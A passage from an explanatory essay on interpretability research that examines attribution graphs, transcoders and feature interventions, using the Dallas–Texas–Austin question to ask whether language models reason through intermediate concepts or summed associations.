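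Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that both routes occur in the same model. They took questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity at each layer into scores for words. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", the English "authentic" typically appeared before "auténtico", but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they detected no trace of the director. Across tasks, the strength of such traces was only weakly related to accuracy, with an r² of 0.22.

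It was much more closely related to the geometry of the task. Traces were weakest where adding one fixed vector t to the vector x of the thing in the question led close to the vector u of the answer. If a model scored each candidate in exactly this way, the score would be

u · (x + t) = u · x + u · t

which is an association with the thing plus an association with the relation, as in the additive system. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't show that the model computes its answers by this sum, only that the direct route is more common where the sum would work well (r² = 0.65). The missing director is not conclusive either, since the logit lens detects an intermediate step only if the model holds it in a form close to the words it would use to say it.

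## Reading a role off an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one next word on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its edges give each feature's direct contribution to later ones. For a feature labelled "Texas", the graph shows what contributed to its activation and what it then affected. The model's answers don't show this part of an inferential role.

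*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and develops it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The Dallas question is the second paper's introductory example.

### From the model to a traceable copy

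The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing, because their non-linear steps make it impossible to follow a contribution through them by simple multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate the output of the MLP layers using sparse features. Write x(ℓ) for the vector that the model holds for a token when it reaches layer ℓ. The transcoder computes the activations of its features at that layer as

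z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

E(ℓ) is the encoder, a table of weights with one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by the vector measures how strongly the vector contains the pattern to which that feature responds. JumpReLU turns the result into zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder then produces an imitation of the MLP output:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

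D(k→ℓ) contains the weights with which features in layer k write to layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder has only the last term, because its features write only to their own layer. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, and penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

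Swapping the MLP layers for the transcoder gives the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on texts where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model made the same prediction as the original on half of these texts.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers adjust the copy so that its activity and output match the original model's exactly on that prompt. The adjusted copy is called the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have effects but no causes. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. Attention patterns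 determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and normalisation factors rescale the vector as it passes through the network.

The corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They measured the divergence by disturbing both models in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. They also switched off features in the original model on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect they measured. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to short steps but less reliable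 for long chains.

### What an edge measures

With attention and normalisation frozen, whatever a feature writes reaches later features through additions and multiplications by constants. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation times a weight:

A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum of d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) e_t, over the layers ℓ from that of s up to the one before t

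Here d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. J(ℓ) represents everything that carries information from one to the other, including attention layers that move it between tokens. If two features are on the same token and we ignore attention, J(ℓ) drops out and the weight is the dot product of the summed decoder vectors with the encoder vector.

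Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that vectors have two entries, that a Texas feature in layer 5 has an activation of 2, and that a "say Austin" feature sits in layer 8. The Texas feature writes (0.3, 0.1) to layer 5, (0.2, 0) to layer 6 and (0.1, 0) to layer 7, which add up to (0.6, 0.1). If the encoder vector of the "say Austin" feature is (1, −1), then

w = 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

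A = 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a Texas feature contributes 1.0 to "say Austin", a "say a capital" feature 0.9, a Dallas feature 0.3 and an error node 0.2, the total is 2.4. With a threshold of 2, the "say Austin" feature is active, but it would have been inactive without Texas (1.4) or without "say a capital" (1.5). With a threshold of 1, it would have stayed active if only one of them were removed. The graph has the same nodes and edges in both cases.

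A graph for a single prompt explains each feature as a sum of contributions. The system of summed associations described earlier has the same form, so that form alone doesn't distinguish concepts from associations. The graph's edges also don't show the threshold that determines whether two premises were both needed or either would have been enough.

Even with a threshold, such a sum can't get all four seasons questions right. Ameisen and colleagues show for arithmetic that if such a feature is active for two pairs of inputs, it must also be active for at least one of the pairs made by swapping their members. A "say summer" feature that was active for both right pairs would therefore also be active for a wrong one, such as spring with "before". A network that gets all four right needs an intermediate layer of features that each respond to a particular combination. Ameisen and colleagues found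 such features, which they call lookup table features, in addition problems. One responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes sums ending in 5. Finding these features in a graph is evidence that the model does more than add up associations, although each one could be a stored combination.

### Pruning, and how much a graph explains

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths. They ignore the signs of the edge weights, rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply the weights along each path and add up the products. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in five hundred edges, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds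 of nodes.

Two scores measure how much of the computation runs through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence.

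In another invented example, the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from the word "Dallas" and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. The replacement score multiplies the shares along a chain, so it tends to fall as reasoning gets longer, even if every step is well explained.

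For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Much of the difference has to do with path length. For an analogy that ends in Denmark, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may be less faithful. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

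### The Dallas graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To read the graph, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts on which each feature was active, gave it a label, and sorted features with related labels into supernodes, which they treat as single nodes. The simplified graph has two strands:

- Features for Dallas promote features for Texas.
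- Features for "capital" promote "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals in general more likely.

The "say Austin" features receive input from both the Texas and "say a capital" features, and they raise the score of "Austin". The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise that score directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the replacement model reasons in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They present this as a hypothesis about Claude itself, which they then test by intervention.

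The full graph also contains direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so Claude appears to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues say parallel routes are typical of their graphs. The shortcut looks like the association between two Texan cities that the sceptic proposed, but a direct edge only means that no other transcoder feature lies between the two it connects. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps that the original model may take, as the Copenhagen example shows.

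The two-step route is only partial evidence against the sceptic. A Texas state occurs between the question and the answer, which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not predict. But the second step has exactly the form of the additive system, with Austin as the item that gets support from both Texas and "say a capital". The model could produce this graph without using the relation between a particular US state and its capital. The graph therefore supports an intermediate state, followed by a combination that could be either an inference or an overlap.

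*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) measures how much of the computation such a diagram covers. It scores two groupings of the Dallas graph for the open model Gemma 2 2B, counting influence as explained only if it passes through grouped features. A published grouping by hand put 21 features into five supernodes and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The paper's automatic grouping of 458 features scored 0.83 and 0.53. The hand-made diagram's replacement score means that 70% of the influence on the answer runs at some point through something the diagram leaves out. Part of this is what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" circuitry, such as features that register that the prompt asks for a fact, but the scores don't measure how large that part is.

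### Which tests a graph can address

Graphs are most useful for the test of activity when a thing is neither mentioned nor about to be said. "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet features labelled "Texas" are active and have positive edges to "say Austin". A feature that only prepared the model to write "Texas" would not need those edges. However, "Texas" may itself be a plausible continuation. In Gemma's graph, Birardi and Paulo's method found a "say Texas" supernode as well as one for Texas, so the model was to some degree preparing to write the word. Only the features in the Texas supernode are good candidates for an intermediate thought.

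The Texas features mediate the inference only if the model uses them to get from the premise to the conclusion. An attribution graph can distinguish them from features that are just as active but have little influence on "Austin", as a cowboy feature might. But the graph's edges describe the local replacement model, while the test for mediation concerns the original model. An active shortcut that bypasses the Texas features also means that they may account for only part of the inference.

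A single graph cannot establish substitution, because it shows what happened on one prompt, not what would have happened with a different state in the same place. Comparing prompts helps a little. The graph for "the capital of the state containing Oakland" has the same layout as the Texas graph, with California and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding positions. We would expect this if the two states had interchangeable roles, but a model with separate circuits for Texan and Californian questions would produce the same pair of graphs.

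Researchers can also investigate recombination and independence from wording by comparing graphs. They would check whether the same Texas features are active when the question is about the state's largest city, or when the prompt describes Dallas without naming it, and whether the edges from those features then lead to the appropriate conclusion. The features must be the same transcoder units, because two graphs can each have a supernode called "Texas" without sharing any features.

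Graphs also provide evidence about exclusion, which the five tests don't cover, and they have one advantage over the model's answers. Edges lead to the scores of possible next words, before the model turns these into probabilities that must sum to one, so a negative edge is a sign of real inhibition. In the graph for the sport that Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues found negative edges from basketball features to "football". Inhibition between features is harder to see because graphs normally include only active features. If the Texas features completely suppressed the California features, California would be absent from the graph, just as it would be if the model had never connected it with the question.

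### Where the labels come from

People or other language models write the feature labels in a graph. To label a feature, analysts usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly. They also consider which next words it promotes and, for the more abstract features in the middle of the network, which other features it connects with.

Using these connections to label features risks circularity. If an analyst calls a feature "Texas" partly because it lies between Dallas and Austin, the label can't be evidence that an internal state for Texas lies between Dallas and Austin. The label has to be based on other texts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of interventions, which protects the intervention tests from this circularity, but not the initial reading of the graph.

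Relying on texts alone can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what came after it in the texts. They had mistaken a state on the premise side of an inference for one on the conclusion side, which is the distinction that matters for an inferential role. They could correct the error because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The same kind of check isn't possible for Texas, because no one can list everything that might be said about it.

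Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the usual sources of labels have a "locality bias" because they describe a unit by what happens at the token where it is active, while its causes and effects may be far away in the text. They measured how much of the activity of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came from the eight preceding tokens, and found that these tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. To study effects, they identified the first-layer neuron that contributed most to each next-word prediction. More than half the time, that neuron was at an earlier token than the one from which the model made its prediction.

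The ADAG system describes each neuron by two profiles. The input profile records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. The system groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes each group's profiles in words. A second model predicts the profiles from that description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured profiles. On supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas question, an expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average for inputs and 0.65 for outputs. The language model's descriptions scored 0.77 and 0.81, though these were its best results out of 20 attempts. The expert did worse on outputs even with the same information, which suggests that people find it harder to say what a group of neurons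 does than what it responds to.

Describing a state by its causes and effects is close to describing its role in Block's sense, so ADAG fits the argument better than labels from texts. But its profiles capture only a small part of any role, because they come from the prompts under study and cover only a few likely next words. When Arora and colleagues ran the whole system on questions about capitals, one resulting group was labeled "Dallas Texas". This group combines the premise (Dallas) with the intermediate step (Texas), so it can't show that the model goes from one to the other.

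Birardi and Paulo address a different ambiguity, which arises from looking at only one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma's layer 20 is most active on the word "is", and could be mistaken for a detector of that word. Their method, probe prompting, measures each feature's activation on a handful of related sentences, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Across these sentences the feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", but by far most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital", where its activation was over 60, compared with 3.6 on the original prompt. They labelled it "say capital". They use fixed rules to sort all features into four kinds: detectors for one word, detectors for a family of related words, features that are active diffusely and seem to reflect a relation or context, and features that promote a word.

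To check the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and boosted those for another. Gemma then gave the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features. The labels clearly identify features that affect the answer, but the test doesn't show that they identify the intermediate step, because Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from seven combinations of features, and some of these included the features for the new answer itself.

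Reading one graph by hand takes an experienced researcher one to two hours, which is partly why the evidence consists of so few examples. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to GPT-5 mini. The model described each feature from five activating texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. They tested the pipeline on graphs from Gemma 2 2B for 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group. In the third, the pruned graph contained no suitable features.

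This is the best evidence so far that the Texas supernode is not a lucky find. However, GPT-5 mini had access to the original question, so the mention of Dallas may have led it to group features under Texas that it would otherwise have described differently. The pipeline also ignored the edges and each feature's layer and position, so the result shows that features for the right state were present and influential enough to survive pruning, but it doesn't show a path from city to state to capital. When Patel and colleagues tried the pipeline on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

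Gemma answered some of the 100 questions wrongly, but the intermediate state was missing from only one graph. The right intermediate state is therefore evidently not enough for a correct answer. This agrees with the behavioural finding that models can often recall both facts separately but fail to combine them, and it suggests that at least some of these failures occur in the second step.

### Are features the right units?

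So far we have assumed that features are the parts of a model whose roles we should study. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, questions this in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts the good evidence that many of the variables a network uses correspond to directions in its activation space. The strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all of them do. Researchers often also assume that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

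One of Smith's counterexamples is a variable that counts how many times a program has gone through a loop. Its function is simple and precise, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs on which it was high would struggle to interpret it. Smith concludes, adapting Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that there is no reason to expect this use to be the same everywhere. In small models, Smith found features that, in one grammatical circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

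Smith's view of meaning is close to the one that the argument from inferential role depends on, and it is a good reason to prefer graphs to lists of activating texts. But if a feature's use changes from one context to another, the feature lacks the stable contribution that Evans's generality constraint requires. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on texts about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the feature's meaning can be consistent while different facets of it matter in different prompts. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model has a concept of Texas or a collection of narrower states that an analyst has grouped under one name.

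The tool itself may produce such collections. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A transcoder-like tool with spare capacity could learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would then not show the six features that the model actually recombines. Ameisen and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for a feature that makes Claude say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with that word, and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific. The researchers group related features by hand into supernodes, so some of the generality in the diagram comes from the analyst. Finding no single Texas feature across many questions would therefore be weak evidence against a concept of Texas, and a supernode that covers all those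 questions is weak evidence for one.

Smith's most radical suggestion is that circuits may come first and features may be a by-product. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for a fact, from tacit representation, where the system behaves in accordance with the fact but no part stands for it. A chess program may represent the board explicitly, yet it can move knights correctly without containing a statement of how they move. A system can't represent all its rules explicitly, because it would then need further rules for using them.

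The Dallas graph fits this picture quite well. It has nodes for Dallas, Texas and Austin, but none for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. That knowledge must lie in the weights behind the edges. Inferential role semantics can accommodate this, because a thinker's readiness to move from one thought to another need not be a further thought. The argument doesn't need the strong hypothesis, since it requires only that some features work as concepts. But a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding concept, which might be present tacitly.

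### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and as a sample biased by what their tools can detect. Such examples can establish that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The 97 capitals questions provide some evidence of how common a mechanism is, but only for one type of question in a small model.

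Reconstruction errors account for some of the failures. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find where the refusal originated. The same could happen on a smaller scale in any graph. An error node that feeds into "say Austin" might contain a second route to the answer, or the part of the computation that combines Texas with "capital".

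Because attention is frozen, a graph also shows what information moved from one word to another without showing why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this only to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which the model searches for the word that followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", back to the "B" in the list without showing how the model identified 1945 as the correct option. Arora and colleagues cite later work by Harish Kamath and colleagues and by Wentao Shu and colleagues that extends tracing to attention.

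This limitation affects some of the most telling questions. For example, a system that only sums associations fails the questions about the house owners' doctors and lawyers. But the prompt for those questions supplies all the facts, so a model probably answers them by attending to the right name. A graph with frozen attention would trace the answer "Carla" back to the word "Carla" in the prompt and omit the step in which the model used the relation. The graph is more informative when the model recalls facts from training, as in the Dallas question, but an overlap of associations can also produce the right answer in those cases.

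## Changing the intermediate step in a multi-hop question

The Dallas graph describes a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers adjusted to match the original on one prompt. To find out whether Claude itself uses the Texas features, they have to change those features in Claude and see what happens to the answer. These interventions most directly test mediation (whether changing the Texas features changes the answer) and substitution (whether replacing them with another state's features produces that state's capital).

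### Inhibiting one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in the Dallas graph in turn by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activation. They then measured the activity of the other groups and checked which word Claude predicted. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. The path through Texas and the path through "say a capital" therefore seem to be separate until they meet at "say Austin".

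Claude's answers also changed in sensible ways. Inhibiting the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. If Claude had stored "Austin" as a single response to the whole question, there would be no reason for its answers to change in these ways.

The same pattern occurs in a case that nobody would call two-step reasoning. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features in their 18-layer model, the score of "basketball" fell sharply, while the other group of features changed much less. They took this to confirm that two parallel paths lead to the answer. The Dallas results likewise show that "Austin" has two sources of support, but not how the model combines them.

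### Putting another place where Texas was

If the Texas features are only inhibited, the capital of any other state is a sensible answer. Replacing them with features for another place tests the more specific prediction that Claude will name that place's capital. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the graph for the Oakland question, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Activating features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta", those for British Columbia "Victoria", those for China "Beijing" and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople".

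Damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the right capital each time, so the injected features must carry information about the particular place. The word "Dallas" was also still in the prompt, and the original graph contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate features can override that route when researchers activate them strongly enough. The swaps don't show how much each route contributes in normal operation.

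Some swaps needed a larger injection, and in those cases the substitute wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism the original prompt activates. This could mean that the model is sensitive to the question, which asks about a state and not a country or an empire. It could also mean that the model uses a narrower mechanism to find state capitals than to find capitals in general, which would count against a single, fully general concept of a capital.

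The strengths are hard to compare, though. Ameisen and colleagues explain that groups of features need different strengths to have an effect, because they differ in how many features they contain and how strongly those features connect to later ones. In one of their experiments, inhibiting a group with a single feature had little effect at a factor of −1 and a visible effect at −5. A group for China might therefore need a greater strength just because the analysts found fewer of the relevant features.

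### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't mention

The medical example has a less familiar intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked what other symptom to check for if it could choose only one. Claude's most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't name.

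In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate features for preeclampsia, which activate features for further symptoms. Pregnancy contributes most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the biliary system (which includes the gallbladder), are also active. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off and Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders.

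This is good evidence of mediation, and "preeclampsia" would not have been a natural next word there, whereas "Texas" arguably is after "Dallas". The change is also orderly, since the answer moves to the other explanation that Claude had active. However, the group labelled "preeclampsia" includes features active on discussions of its symptoms. Inhibiting the group therefore removes some of the premise along with some of the conclusion, and it would be surprising if Claude still asked about visual disturbances. A swap would be more informative, for example replacing preeclampsia with a condition that wasn't already a candidate.

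### The same circuit in another model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studies one closed model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the capitals experiment on the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For the Dallas question, the researchers traced a circuit of 257 neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into the same six groups as in Claude: Dallas, Texas, "capital", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group had only two neurons. The matching groups make it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

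They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, as in Claude. Changing five of the six groups could change the top answer, but changing the "state" group could not. This exception matters because the inference depends on the relation in the question. Dallas is in a state, a county and a country, and the question has a different answer for each. If the "state" neurons carry this part of the question, changing them should mean that Llama is no longer limited to Texas. Other neurons may carry it as well, or Dallas may activate the Texas neurons whatever the question asks, in which case the first step is itself an association. Asking for the capital of the country containing Dallas would help to test this. If the first step depends on the relation, the Texas neurons should no longer affect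 the answer.

The study also examined one "say a capital" neuron across 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, changing this neuron alone switched Llama's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* treats this as evidence that the model takes the step from state to capital internally. The result certainly shows that "Texas" was a strong candidate for the next word, so the Texas neurons may have been preparing the model to say "Texas" as well as supporting "Austin".

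### The same results from addition

We would also expect all of these results if the step after Texas worked like the additive system described earlier. Suppose Texas adds 1 to the score of every Texan city and "capital" adds 1 to the score of every capital.

In this model of the interventions, inhibition reverses the sign of a contribution, and California adds 1 to the score of each Californian city. The scores are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

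| Intervention | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Austin |
| Inhibit Texas | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Sacramento |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Houston |
| Replace Texas with California | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | Sacramento |

The system names another state's capital when Texas is removed, names a city that isn't a capital when "say a capital" is removed, and gives the right answer after the swap. It can also explain why some injections need to be larger. If the wording of the question favours the capitals of US states over other capitals, a feature for China needs a larger injection to make "Beijing" the top answer. The system is also consistent with the result for the single neuron in Llama. For example, if the Texas neurons add 1.5 to "Texas" and 1 to "Austin", and the "say a capital" neuron adds another 1 to "Austin",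 then "Austin" wins by 2 to 1.5. Removing that neuron lowers "Austin" to 1, so "Texas" wins.

Even on the additive reading, the answer depends on an intermediate internal state specific to Texas, since a direct link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain why substituting California features produces "Sacramento". Whether the model applies a relation to Texas remains in dispute, and any number of successful swaps between U.S. states can't settle it.

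### Questions that would separate the readings

A further experiment could combine the swap with the recombination test by asking for the state's largest city or governor instead of its capital. Lindsey and colleagues took their California features from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento", so some of these features might help to prepare that answer. If the features represent the state, injecting them into a question about another state's largest city should produce "Los Angeles", whereas any that prepare "Sacramento" should still push the model towards that answer.

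Newer Claude models offer something close to this test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens and applies it to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the tool finds a direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to say the word, either now or later. Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at layer ℓ and token t. The tool computes

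J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand prompts and all pairs of tokens in which t′ is t or comes after it. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer. Combining J(ℓ) with the weights that turn the last layer into word scores gives one direction per word. Averaging over many prompts matters, because it picks out a general readiness to mention something, not its use in a single sentence.

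Anthropic reports that once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Evans's generality constraint requires this kind of flexibility, which is evidence against a separate "France" state for each type of question. But the additive system is equally flexible, because currencies and continents are different kinds of answer, like the creators and release years in the questions about programming languages. Asking about a governor has the same weakness as evidence.

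A decisive test needs the same two possible answers throughout and a relation that can be reversed, such as "after" and "before". For example, a model can be asked which season comes after the one containing April, and which comes before it. The intermediate step in both questions is spring, and the answers are summer and winter, respectively. If the model uses the relation, replacing the spring features with autumn features should change its answer from "summer" to "winter" in the "after" question, and from "winter" to "summer" in the "before" question.

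A sum of associations can't produce both changes. Let D(x) again be the amount by which x goes more strongly with summer than with winter. Replacing spring with autumn changes summer's lead over winter by

D(autumn) − D(spring)

whatever the relation is. If this pushes the answer towards winter in the "after" question, it must push towards winter in the "before" question as well. In a model that uses the relation, the same intervention has opposite effects. Passing this test would rule out the additive reading but not a stored table, since texts often state which season follows which.

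Researchers could also look for effects beyond addition on the Dallas question itself, by inhibiting two groups separately and together. Let s(T, C) be the score of "Austin", where T and C are 1 if the Texas and "say a capital" features are left alone and 0 if they are switched off. The interaction between them is

I = s(1, 1) − s(0, 1) − s(1, 0) + s(0, 0)

If the effects of the two groups add up, I is zero. In the earlier invented example, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.4 with both groups, 1.4 without Texas, 1.5 without "say a capital" and 0.5 without either. Without a threshold, I = 2.4 − 1.4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. With a threshold of 2, only the first of the four totals activates the feature, so both groups are necessary and I = 2.4. With a threshold of 1, the first three totals activate it, so either group is enough and I = −0.5. The interventions can therefore distinguish cases that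 look the same in the graph.

This test must use raw scores, because converting them to probabilities introduces interactions of its own. A sharp drop in the probability of "Austin" would therefore prove little. Even in the raw scores, some interaction is likely simply because the model rescales its vectors at every layer. A large positive value would show that Texas and "capital" work jointly, but not that they do so through the relation between a state and its capital, since a feature that responds only to this one combination would give the same result. The interaction test is therefore best used to supplement the seasons test, in which the effect has to change direction.

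### How much of the agreement is automatic

So far, we have taken the effects of the interventions at face value. Part of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed by the way in which the researchers intervene. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its contribution afresh at each layer of a normal forward pass risks counting it twice, since a change at layer 2 may already have altered what the model computes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a technique called constrained patching:

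1. They choose a range of layers for the intervention.
2. They calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if only the chosen features changed.
3. They hold the MLP outputs at these values and let the model run normally after the last layer of the range, except that attention patterns stay as they were on the original prompt.

Within the range, a change in one feature can't set off a chain of further changes, so its only effects are the direct ones already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that one gets these direct effects "for free". In the invented example, the Texas feature contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to "say Austin". If researchers set its activation to −2, it contributes −1.0. When the range extends to the layer of "say Austin", the input to "say Austin" has to fall by 2.0, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph.

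Effects further along are the real test. If the graph has Dallas exciting Texas and Texas exciting "say Austin", inhibiting Dallas will lower Texas almost automatically, but the fall in "say Austin" and in the score of the word "Austin" may not be automatic. The features that didn't change call for the same caution, because a "say a capital" feature inside the range with no direct connection from Dallas cannot respond. The separation of the two strands may therefore partly repeat the graph. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly treat changes in the model's output as the most important form of validation, and by that standard the swap to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the changes in the other features.

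Researchers also have some freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. This kind of search makes a large effect easier to find, and a control with random features helps show how much the search contributes. Birardi and Paulo included such a control in their swaps on Gemma, and the random features almost never produced the target capital.

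### Strong pushes and dormant directions

Switching the features off is often not enough to change the model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, and they often injected new features at well above their typical strength. A negative activation puts a transcoder feature in a state it never reaches in normal operation.

Their explanation is that the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. If Claude also represents Texas in features that the analysts missed, or in activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce, setting the known features to zero leaves the rest in place, and setting them to negative values helps cancel it. That would be a harmless reason for strong interventions, but such interventions may also disrupt the model in ways that happen to look meaningful. In the sum 36 + 59, inhibiting the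 features for the final 6 made Claude answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the first result.

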